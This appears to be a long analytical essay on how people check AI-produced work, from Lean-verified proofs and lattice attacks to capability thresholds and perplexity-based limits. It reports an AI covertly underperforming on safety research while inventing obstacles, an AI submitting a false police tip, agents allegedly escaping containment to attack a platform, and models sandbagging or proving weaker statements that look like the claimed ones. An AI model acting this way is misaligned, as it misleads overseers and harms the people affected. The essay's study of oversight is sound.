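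To get there, the panel had to turn a general theorem into the cost of attacking particular systems. A structured lattice has *k* components of size *n*. For a fixed *k*, the new algorithm takes roughly *n*^(*c* log *n*) steps, where *c* is a constant. With logarithms to base 2, that equals 2^(*c*(log *n*)²), which eventually grows much more slowly than the exponential cost of older attacks. But an algorithm can have a slowly growing cost and still start out hopelessly expensive. Suppose an older attack takes 2^140 steps when *n* is 256, the new one takes 2^1000, and *k* stays the same:

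| Size of each component (*n*) | Older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^140 | 2^1000 |
| 1,024 | 2^560 | 2^1563 |
| 4,096 | 2^2240 | 2^2250 |
| 8,192 | 2^4480 | 2^2641 |

In this example the new attack wins only when *n* is above about 4,000. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and get extra security by raising *k*, which also makes the new attack much slower. For the smallest versions of both standards, the panel estimated that the attack would actually need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, even on assumptions that favour the attacker.

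The panel used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate the resources it would need. This often calls for caution, because a model that overestimated those resources would make the standards look safer than they are. Here the margin is so wide that the panel's conclusion would hold even if the estimate were vastly too high. The discovery of a better attack algorithm is a bigger concern than an error in the estimate.

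The quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson assessed the attack without the papers, using only the main paper's title and what others had said about it (Aaronson, 2026, *Now It Can Be Told*). He correctly saw no imminent danger, but wrote that the structured problems "can no longer be considered quantumly hard" and expected the field to fall back on unstructured lattices. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes an update adding that the computation the attack needs also grows exponentially with a power of the number of components. Aaronson called this the most important new information, because the effect on real encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve that part. The panel's main advantage over Aaronson was probably having access to the work rather than having 21 members.

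The panel's size and range were more useful for deciding what to do next. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, since quantum computers could break the older encryption with far fewer resources. It also encouraged them to combine schemes that rest on different mathematics, and to build systems that make any one scheme easy to replace. This advice limits the damage if the panel's verdict is wrong.

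NIST (2026) announced on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. Anthropic had said that the algorithm lowered its "long-term confidence" in both standards, according to a Reuters report that Tsai quotes. The two positions are compatible, because a standard can be secure now and still be more likely to fail in ten years than people had thought. Ryan had expected the consequences for the standards to take weeks or months to sort out, so NIST's assessment, announced three days after publication, is unlikely to be final.

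### What Lean settles

The panel could concentrate on costs and consequences partly because the proofs in all four of Anthropic's lattice papers were written in Lean, a proof-checking program. Lean had already checked whether each step followed from the ones before, which is usually the part that takes a mathematical referee longest.

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In 1998 he announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, that had not been checked this way. It had some 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computation. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, recounts that a panel of referees worked on it for years, couldn't check all the computations,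 and declared itself "99% certain". Hales then led a project to formalise the proof, and by the time it finished in 2014, a proof checker had verified what the referees could not.

Checking the Riemann hypothesis proof took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities applied four criteria from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard:

| What has to be true | How people established it |
|---|---|
| The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library |
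| The code compiles | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| The code proves that statement and not a similar one | Two independent tools compared the two |
| The proof is valid | Lean's own kernel, the small program that checks each step, accepted it, as did several independently written checkers |

Only the first criterion needs a mathematician. The others need a computer and some care, so outsiders could repeat those checks. Repetition matters because checkers can have bugs and because people increasingly use AI to run the checks. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the post in which Buzzard set out the criteria, mentions a bug that had affected Lean's reliability. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, so one Anthropic product helped check the output of another, which would have been a weak point if he had been the only one to check.

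#### Proving the wrong statement

The first criterion is where an AI could most easily mislead an overseer, deliberately or not. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) illustrates this with a simple inequality. For any two numbers *a* and *b* that are at least 0, the square root of *ab* is no larger than (*a* + *b*)/2. An AI might instead assume that both numbers are at least 1. Lean would accept a proof of this weaker statement, and the file would look almost the same.

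They then audited ten linked projects on fast multiplication from a public platform. Of the five that the platform marked as proved, three had established the full claim and two covered only special cases. In a separate session, an AI working on an open problem produced 21 theorems that Lean accepted, but none brought the problem closer to a proof.

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 shows the same problem on a larger scale. About 45% came with some Lean code, according to Xena. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Buzzard's finding that, for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to settle an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw only "checked in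 Lean" could have been misled in these cases.

Anthropic's lattice papers need the same scrutiny. In Number 10's note *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), the computer scientist Richard DeMillo points out that a formally correct proof may not match every published claim, and links to Anthropic's own file of "departures".

AI can help check whether a formal statement matches the original claim, but it is not yet reliable. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test in which 17.9% of the results that Gemini 3.8 Flash classed as formalised had been formalised only in a weaker form. GPT-6 Sol never made that mistake, but it recognised only about half of the results that people really had formalised. A cautious organisation could accept the results that a model like GPT-6 Sol classes as formalised and have people check the rest.

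The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually easy case because mathematicians had agreed on its formal statement before anyone had a proof. For a new program or scientific claim, someone has to write the formal statement first. Nobody knows how to write one for much of what overseers worry about, such as whether a report is honest or an experiment measures the right thing.

#### Making the author do the work

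Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist with no mathematical training, describes how Lean can also change who has to check a proof. He had submitted a long proof that no 3 × 3 magic square can consist of nine different square numbers. A reviewer declined to look for the error, explaining that proofs of this claim nearly always contain a subtle mistake and that few number theorists would agree to search for it. The reviewer suggested that he formalise the proof in Lean with the help of AI. Fukui spent months doing so and found that his argument depended on a claim he had never proved.

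The procedure exposed the gap even though the reviewer never located it and spent very little time on the paper. An organisation that oversees AI can make the same demand by requiring an AI to supply a formal proof, a failing test or a reproducible calculation with its work. The AI then does the hard part of the search, and people only have to confirm the result.

### Rewriting a model's proof

A proof that Lean accepts can still be impossible to learn from. In October 2026 two specialists in fast algorithms, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, took a more laborious approach to a proof by an internal Anthropic model. Their paper, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP…*, concerns the standard problems of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero (3SUM) and finding the shortest route between every two points in a network (all-pairs shortest paths, or APSP).

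The usual methods for 3SUM take about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, and those for shortest paths take about *n*³ for a network of *n* points. Researchers had assumed that nobody could reduce either exponent, and had used that assumption to argue that many other problems are hard too. The new exponents, 1.9992 and 2.9995, refute both assumptions, though they make almost no practical difference. With a million numbers, *n*^1.9992 is only about 1% smaller than *n*².

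According to a note by Vassilevska Williams on the write-up, the two simplified and strengthened what the model had produced. This is a demanding check, because it's hard to shorten an argument or strengthen its result without understanding which steps matter. Restating an argument in one's own words also tends to expose gaps, much as formalising did for Fukui.

It also leaves people who can explain the result, find its limits and recognise related mistakes in the model's later work. But it takes up the time of people who are in very short supply. Two experts can do this for a landmark result, but not for 722 papers in a month.

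### What institutions have missed

The lattice panel was checking an attack, and someone who finds an attack can demonstrate it. Checking that something is safe is harder in this important respect, because nobody can demonstrate that no attack exists.

HAWK, a digital signature scheme, was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a significant weakness in it. The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 in computing. The weakness cut the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version, HAWK-256, from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million, according to The Hacker News (2026). For the largest version, it cut the estimate from 2^288 to 2^182, which is still far too many steps to carry out. HAWK's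 designers withdrew the scheme the next day, as *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* later reported.

HAWK's two years of review may have been less thorough than they sound. The length of the review doesn't show how many hours people spent attacking HAWK, and cryptographers had other candidates to study. As with the 18-year-old firmware flaw, it's hard to know whether earlier reviewers missed the weakness or barely looked for it. The Cryptography Incident Review Group asked AI labs to report which systems resisted attack, what the labs tried, and how much effort they put into each system. Such records would let others judge how much weight to give a claim that nobody has found a flaw.

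HAWK also counts partly in favour of institutions. An AI reviewer finally found the weakness before the scheme was in use, when it was still easy to fix. The next review panel could use that AI system from the start.

#### Faults that no single output reveals

On 4 November 2026, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as research to make models more capable. OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed this. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had essentially no such gap.

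A better monitor might have caught an invented obstacle. But a reviewer who looks at one poor result often can't tell whether the model underperformed deliberately or failed honestly, because it fails most of these items under either description. The gap between 10% and 16% appears only across many items. Detecting a gap that size with 80% probability takes roughly 500 items under each description if the results are independent, and more if they aren't.

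This case shows that an organisation can detect something that none of its reviewers could, however expert, but it has to know what to compare. After staff noticed odd behaviour, OpenAI ran the same tasks under two descriptions, which revealed the gap. A company that never made this comparison could review thousands of outputs one by one and conclude that its model wasn't very good at safety research. Even with the comparison, OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

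#### Faults that nobody looked for

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It was one of several unintended actions on real websites that Anthropic disclosed in October. The tip was marked as spam, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip…*.

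Almost anyone who read a record of the action, even without expertise, would have seen that something was wrong. The delay most likely happened because no person or program was looking for such actions in the right place, and a 90% detection rate doesn't help with work that nobody reads. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which reduced the number of actions that could cause harm rather than adding people to review them.

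### Too much to check

The more time a panel spends on one piece of work, the less it has for others. Suppose five reviewers each have time for one review and a 50% chance of spotting any given fault. Five pieces of AI work arrive, all equally important and equally likely to contain faults. By the detection formula, all five reviewers together would catch 97% of the faults in one piece, but the other four pieces would go unread.

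| Reviewers per piece | Share of pieces reviewed | Faults caught in a reviewed piece | Share of all faults caught | The same, if each reviewer finds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 38% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 20% | 97% | 19% | 4.5% |

Reviewers catch more faults when they each check different work, because a second reviewer of the same work partly repeats what the first has done. When faults are hard to find, there is less repetition, so reviewers assigned to the same work catch only slightly fewer faults.

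There are still good reasons to concentrate reviewers. One reason is that some pieces can do far more damage than others. If one of the five pieces accounts for more than about 52% of the expected harm, assigning all five reviewers to it prevents more harm than assigning one to each piece. An allocation between these two is usually better still. The important piece should get a second reviewer once it accounts for more than a third of the harm, and all five only if it accounts for more than 80%. In general, each reviewer should go where they would prevent the most harm, given where the others are already assigned.

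Concentrating reviewers on one piece also makes sense if unreviewed work can wait. Suppose each piece contains one serious fault. With separate reviews, the organisation releases all five pieces and, on average, 2.5 faults. If everyone reviews one piece and the organisation holds back the rest, it releases one piece and, on average, 0.03 faults. This is much slower, but the delay may be justified for a decision such as whether to release a new model. Anthropic did something similar with the lattice results, keeping the papers private for two weeks while the panel studied them.

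A joint review can also catch faults that lie between two specialists' fields, which separate reviews would miss.

#### When fixing is the bottleneck

Finding flaws is of little use if nobody has time to deal with them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of software flaws found by AI. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* covered a critical review of the ledger by the security firm VulnCheck. The review counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% had a recorded fix.

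The true share could be higher, since some reports were probably recent and maintainers may fix a flaw without anyone updating the ledger. Still, a gap this large suggests a shortage of people who can confirm a report, write a repair and make sure it breaks nothing else. A system that finds twice as many flaws would mostly lengthen the queue. Ranking the flaws by danger, or supplying a tested repair with each report, would help more.

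Institutions that certify security also have queues, and an overseer with too few staff leaves much of the work unchecked, however good its procedures are. CyberScoop quotes a NIST official who said the agency had made progress despite losing staff, but would be much further ahead with its queue if it had kept them.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, make a similar complaint about OpenAI's 722 papers. They argue that mass-produced proofs will demand more attention than people have, so people will no longer be able to separate the valuable results from the rest. This seems too pessimistic about correctness, because computers can check formal proofs about as fast as AI can write them, and people need to read only the statements. The argument is more convincing about understanding, which still takes the kind of effort that Alman and Vassilevska Williams put in.

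### Assessors inside the labs

In all these cases, the outsiders could see only what a company had chosen to share or do in public. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced plans to give some outside assessors more regular access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, from October, compares these assessors to the examiners who work inside large banks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November.

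| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six staff of METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto reports | Assessors publish independently |
| What the company can do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

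Access could help assessors find failures that outsiders have trouble seeing. Assessors who can read incident records might learn of something like the police tip before the company is ready to announce it. To detect covert underperformance, they would need to run a model many times under different descriptions, and preferably read its reasoning. OpenAI had already let some outside testers use models without their safeguards and given others direct access to models' reasoning, which helped them look for deliberate underperformance.

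Outsiders may also make different mistakes from a company's own staff. Employees who designed a test are likely to share assumptions about what it measures, and they may be reluctant to delay a product that their colleagues have worked on for a year. OpenAI's arrangement has an advantage here because it involves four organisations with different methods. METR works with both companies, which makes them easier to compare, but anything METR overlooks could go unnoticed at both.

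Six people can read only a tiny fraction of what a company's models do, so it matters a lot whether they can choose what to examine. Employee-like access should let METR's staff follow a lead from one team to another. An agreed scope makes it easier to plan a thorough study, but an assessor who notices something worrying outside that scope may have to ask permission to investigate it.

The right to publish matters because assessors may have to rely on a regulator, a customer or the company's own board to act on what they find. Redactions can weaken a report even when the company makes them for good reasons. If the evidence for an assessor's conclusion is confidential, readers have to take the assessor's word for it, whereas anyone can rerun the checks on the Riemann hypothesis proof. A delay can matter even more, because a report published a month after a model's release is too late to inform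 the decision to release it, though it may improve the next decision.

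## Which yardstick capability thresholds use, and which they should use

AI companies try to settle some safety decisions before they have a finished model they want to release. A *capability threshold* is a level of AI ability at which a developer or law requires stronger safeguards. Most thresholds describe either someone the AI could help or someone whose work it could take over, so whoever writes one has to choose a yardstick.

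### Who the thresholds refer to

The table lists thresholds from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development.

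| Company | What the AI could do | Human party |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Individuals or groups with basic technical training |
| Anthropic | Help make new kinds | A well-resourced team that lacks a rare specialist |
| Anthropic | Replace AI researchers | The company's entire research staff, at up to five times the cost |
| OpenAI (High) | Help make known biological or chemical threats | Novices with basic relevant training |
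| OpenAI (Critical) | Help make new ones | An expert |
| OpenAI (High) | Speed up AI research | Every OpenAI researcher, as if each had gained a mid-career engineer |
| OpenAI (Critical) | Fully automate AI research | Unclear: the AI is a "superhuman research-scientist agent" |
| Google DeepMind | Help with weapons of mass destruction | Actors with low to medium resources |
| Google DeepMind | Replace AI researchers | Any Google team that works on improving AI, at about the same cost |

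For new kinds of weapon, OpenAI's threshold depends on what an expert could do with the model, while Anthropic's depends on whether the model could replace the expert on a team. Anthropic has in mind a program that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs but lacks specialists of whom there may be only hundreds in the world. A model that knew everything such a specialist knows would cross Anthropic's threshold, but it might not cross OpenAI's, since it could add little to what the specialist can already do. A model that only made the specialist faster might cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

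The baseline in these comparisons is also limited to the tools of an earlier year. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing a date avoids the ratchet effect of comparing each model only with the last. But the comparison gets harder to test each year, since a control group in 2026 has to avoid the AI summaries built into ordinary search engines.

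Some thresholds describe the target instead of the attacker. In the *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches High in cybersecurity if it can automate attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", whoever is using it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets Californian and European law, repeats most of this wording but adds that the model helps "small organizations". To assess the risk of losing control of models, the same document compares them with an expert, and then with "the most expert humans". OpenAI describes most of these loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

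### One scientist or the whole staff

The thresholds for AI research are hard to compare because they use different human yardsticks and different signs of progress. OpenAI's Critical level can also be met if AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. Anthropic's threshold can be met even if AI has not replaced the whole staff, provided that AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two did before.

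Anthropic notes that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. To put the thresholds on one scale, suppose that the rate of progress rises with the square root of research labour, so doubling the rate takes four times the labour. Suppose also that AI does its share of the work almost instantly, and that people spend all their time on the rest. If AI does a share *f* of the work, the staff can complete 1/(1 − *f*) times as much, so AI must do 75% of the work to match the effect of four times the labour.

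| Threshold | Labour, compared with before | Speed of progress | Share of work done by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's extra engineer for each researcher | 2 times | 1.4 times | 50% |
| Anthropic's doubled progress | 4 times | 2 times | 75% |
| OpenAI's generation in a fifth of the time | 25 times | 5 times | 96% |
| Anthropic's replacement of the whole staff | | | 100% |

The table counts an engineer as equal to a researcher and ignores shortages of computing power, which would raise the required shares. But it suggests that research could speed up dramatically while AI still could not replace the staff. A threshold based only on full replacement would be reached too late, so Anthropic had good reason to include the other test.

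The "superhuman research-scientist agent" is the hardest entry to place. If it only has to beat a typical scientist, copies of it might replace many people without producing anything that the best scientists would find hard to judge. If it has to beat every scientist, a company could automate nearly all its research before reaching the threshold, as long as a few people were still better at choosing what to study. OpenAI calls this test a leading indicator, which suggests that it should be met before the fivefold speed-up, but the wording doesn't guarantee that order.

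### How the unit changes the evidence

An *uplift trial* measures how much AI helps people with a task by giving it to some participants and not to others. Two early trials on biological threats tested different units. One of them, RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), tested teams. It gave 12 teams of about three people up to seven weeks to produce plans. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had a language model. Experts found no statistically significant difference in how viable the two groups' plans were.

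OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 100 people who worked alone. Half had doctorates in biology and half were students. All had the internet, and a random half of each group also had GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, average scores with GPT-4 were 0.88 points higher among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students. Neither difference was statistically significant.

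Both trials found no clear effect, but RAND's could have missed a much larger effect than OpenAI's. A team counts as one result however many people are in it. With four teams against eight, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.9 standard deviations, which is very large. With 25 people against 25, as in each half of OpenAI's trial, the difference needs to be only about 0.8. Scores probably vary less between teams than between individuals, which would narrow this gap but not close it. The RAND result is therefore weak evidence that AI didn't help teams, even though testing teams is more realistic than testing individuals.

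How much AI appears to help may also depend on whether a trial tests individuals or teams. In the Procter & Gamble experiment, AI improved individuals' proposals more than twice as much as those of pairs, probably because a colleague had already supplied some of what the chatbot offered. If the same is true of attackers, a trial on individuals will overstate how much AI helps a team. A team that lacks one crucial specialist could be an exception, because AI might supply the missing expertise.

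More recent trials have mostly tested individuals. In a small trial of Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic reported in 2025, people with the model averaged 63% on written plans, compared with 25% for people with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) had 153 novices do laboratory work over about eight weeks. Four novices with AI and five without it completed the main series of tasks. A later analysis suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty range included no effect.

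Writing plans and doing laboratory work test different things, so these results don't contradict each other. The laboratory trial is closer to what a threshold about novices describes. But when so few people succeed, a trial with 153 participants is too small to reliably detect a doubling of the success rate. None of these four trials shows what a stronger model from late 2026 would do.

None of them tests Anthropic's threshold for new weapons either. A direct test would use a harmless task of similar difficulty and compare three kinds of team: one with no specialist, one with a specialist, and one with the AI in the specialist's place. The AI would cross the threshold if its teams did about as well as the teams with a specialist. But if there are only 300 such specialists in the world, a trial with 20 would need to recruit 7% of them. So companies will probably have to rely on specialists'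 judgement of the AI's work, which is much cheaper but doesn't show what a team could do with the AI.

### A limit with no human yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a limit that doesn't require human participants. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argues for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A lab would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested measure of progress is *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

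OpenAI's chief scientist had argued for it a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that most of what AI systems can do comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data, so the quality of the predictor is the best thing to track. That quality is measured after *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before any later training.

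The model gives a probability to every possible next *token*, or fragment of text. Its *loss* is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives the losses below, which OpenAI measured on internal code kept out of training.

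| Point on OpenAI's scale | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Models began to solve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects the next new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% to 51% |

Loss has practical advantages as a warning sign. A lab can measure it without recruiting anyone, and before a model has learned to act as an agent. Loss also falls when algorithms improve, which a limit on computing power, like the one in the Sanders and Casar bill, would not capture. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls perplexity a natural measure for many ways of pacing AI development (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

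But the numbers don't correspond in any obvious way to what people can do. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Testing people on the same task wouldn't help much, because in 2022 Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even quite small language models of the time. If "relative to people" meant relative to their perplexity, AI would have passed the limit years ago, when it was much worse than people at almost everything useful.

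#### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal but set out three drawbacks. One, from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), is that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code by getting rewards for good results. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit based on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

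OpenAI's own figures support this. Mowshowitz notes that they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, because most of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining.

Kaplan's next objection is that a lab could easily make its loss look worse, for example by changing how it trains a model, without making the model any less capable. The choice of tokens also affects the loss per token, even if nobody is cheating. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, and each has a total loss of 1,000. If one divides the file into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,000, their losses per token are 0.80 and 1.00. Dividing by the number of characters would fix this problem, but labs also measure their loss on different code. The Rupture Brief reports that Kaplan considers the two companies' scales incomparable for that reason. An outside assessor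 could test both companies' models on the same secret text, though other differences between the models would still affect the scores.

The third objection is that if labs could not improve pretraining any further, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be the more dangerous way to make progress. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

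These are strong objections to a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki proposed basing limits on loss "and other measurements", as Kaplan acknowledges. Kaplan would add a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The last two depend on people as well as the model, since a model evades a particular overseer and speeds up the work of a particular staff.

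The first limit in OpenAI's proposal is supposed to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the plan as a fancy way of having no limits. That is too harsh if labs agree on a demanding test of whether people can monitor models. Without one, a lab could cross a precisely measured loss threshold by making a vague claim about its safeguards.

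### Lone experts as an early warning

The main argument for using the lone expert as the yardstick is that each result requires fewer people. With 60 qualified people, a company can get 60 results from individuals but only 12 from teams of five. It can also repeat the test for every new model. Since a team usually does better than its typical member, an AI will usually overtake individuals first, which gives the company time to prepare before it overtakes teams.

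A warning triggered when a model beats a lone expert may come so early that people learn to ignore it. MAI-DxO already beats generalist doctors at difficult diagnoses, but few would say that hospitals need the safeguards meant for an AI that no hospital can check. A company that applied its strictest rules each time this happened would either stop most of its work or weaken the rules.

It could instead treat the result as a reason to run a more expensive test. Anthropic's policy suggests something similar, that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might trigger weaker versions of its safeguards for automated research. OpenAI also uses cheap tests mainly to rule out danger. It says passing one doesn't establish that a model has reached a threshold, and it then looks at further evidence, such as expert red-teaming.

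A lone-expert test can miss dangers that come from quantity. A model might never write a better phishing email than a skilled criminal, but it could write a million mediocre ones. For such harms, the test has to compare total output as well as quality.

### Teams and the work they do

People rarely design a weapon, build an AI model or run a large cyberattack alone, so a team is the natural comparison for thresholds about such work. Comparing an AI with a team also avoids giving the AI credit for having many kinds of knowledge that a group of ordinary specialists would have between them.

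"A team" is a vague yardstick, because it could mean three strangers working for an afternoon or 50 colleagues who have worked together for a decade. The FrontierMath teams' results depended partly on which fields their members knew, and a company that chose its comparison team after seeing the AI's results could get nearly any answer it wanted. Using teams also makes trials slow and imprecise, as the RAND study shows.

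Companies can partly avoid this by using work that real teams have already done. Suppose six engineers took ten weeks to rebuild a training system in 2024. The company can give the same starting point to an AI that hasn't seen the solution, and compare the time, cost and result. Twenty such comparisons would be more informative than one with a specially assembled team. They would also show how much help the AI needed from people, which its final score may not reflect.

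Most kinds of misuse have no comparable set of records. Harmless substitute tasks can help, but someone still has to argue that a team's performance on them predicts what attackers would achieve.

### Institutions as overseers

An institution is the right comparison for judging whether anyone can still control an AI. Control depends on staff, automated monitors, outside assessors and managers who can stop a release, and a weakness in one may not matter if another catches the problem.

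Companies can easily use this yardstick to make their oversight look better than it is. A company might argue that it could find any serious fault if it assigned 20 experts and waited a month. Even if that is true, it is irrelevant when the usual review takes ten minutes. The company can also answer every failure by pointing to a new team or tool it plans to introduce, so that the threshold never applies.

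Evaluators should test the institution as it operates now, by planting errors in the AI's ordinary work without warning the reviewers. Timing matters as much as detection. If overseers eventually notice 90% of harmful actions, but only a third of those in time to stop them, they prevent 30% of the total. According to The Rupture Brief, California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped containment in July 2026 and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face for more than two days. Recognising an attack like that takes no special expertise, so the overseer's speed would matter more than its knowledge.

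Such tests also need a rule for uncertain results. Suppose a company has to catch at least 80% of planted faults and catches 150 out of 200. The rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 81%, so the true rate might still be 80% or higher. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had. The same rule applied to oversight would require the company to act as if it had failed the test.

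A more serious objection is that the overseer may be unable to tell when it has fallen behind, because an AI's own faults may be harder to find than those planted to test the overseer. Having a strong model plant and hide the faults would make the test harder. OpenAI's middle tier for loss of control already includes models that can insert flaws "that survive expert review". But a model might deliberately plant faults that are easy to find. The *Preparedness Framework* calls this kind of underperformance *sandbagging* and suggests assuming that the model has the highest ability it could plausibly be hiding.

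The institution's detection rate for planted faults is probably an upper limit on its rate for real ones, so a sensible threshold would leave a margin. A company that waits to act until its reviewers miss most planted faults has very likely been missing most real ones for some time.

### Attackers, workforces and overseers

These arguments are reasons to choose the yardstick by the kind of harm. Misuse thresholds would compare AI with the likely attacker, automation thresholds with the workforce that AI would replace, and oversight thresholds with the actual overseer working at its actual speed. Current frameworks already follow much of this approach, but it isn't always clear how to apply it.

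#### Misuse

A company doesn't know whether an attack is more likely to come from capable groups, which may be rare, or from the many unskilled people who would nearly always fail. Suppose 10,000 novices each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster and ten skilled teams each have a one-in-a-thousand chance. Each group accounts for an expected 0.01 disasters. If AI makes the novices ten times as likely to succeed and the teams twice as likely, it adds 0.09 expected disasters from the novices and 0.01 from the teams. With 1,000 skilled teams instead of ten, it would add one expected disaster from the teams, more than it adds from the novices.

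These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. The lack of estimates favours having several misuse thresholds, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, over choosing a single attacker. It also means a trial alone can't establish the danger, because it measures how much AI helps a participant, not how many people would attempt an attack.

A company's safeguards should be able to stop the attacker on whom it bases its threshold. For known weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers show that individuals and relatively small teams won't become much more dangerous. For automated research, it extends the recommendation to teams backed by leading states and to the developer's own employees, including its chief executive. Another of Anthropic's criteria for automated research compares internal red-teaming with a bounty crowd, but this only partly tests whether safeguards can stop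 these attackers.

#### Automation

The workforce is a better yardstick for automation than the lone scientist because it includes all the jobs that have to get done. A model may be brilliant at experiments but unable to decide which ones deserve a month of computing time. The Rupture Brief reports Pachocki's view that current models help researchers turn ideas into working results but don't yet drive a research program. Perplexity can't be used to measure that difference.

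The difficulty is that the relevant evidence is inside the company. METR could state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could still say which conclusions relied on redacted material, but it adds that much of that material had more than one plausible interpretation.

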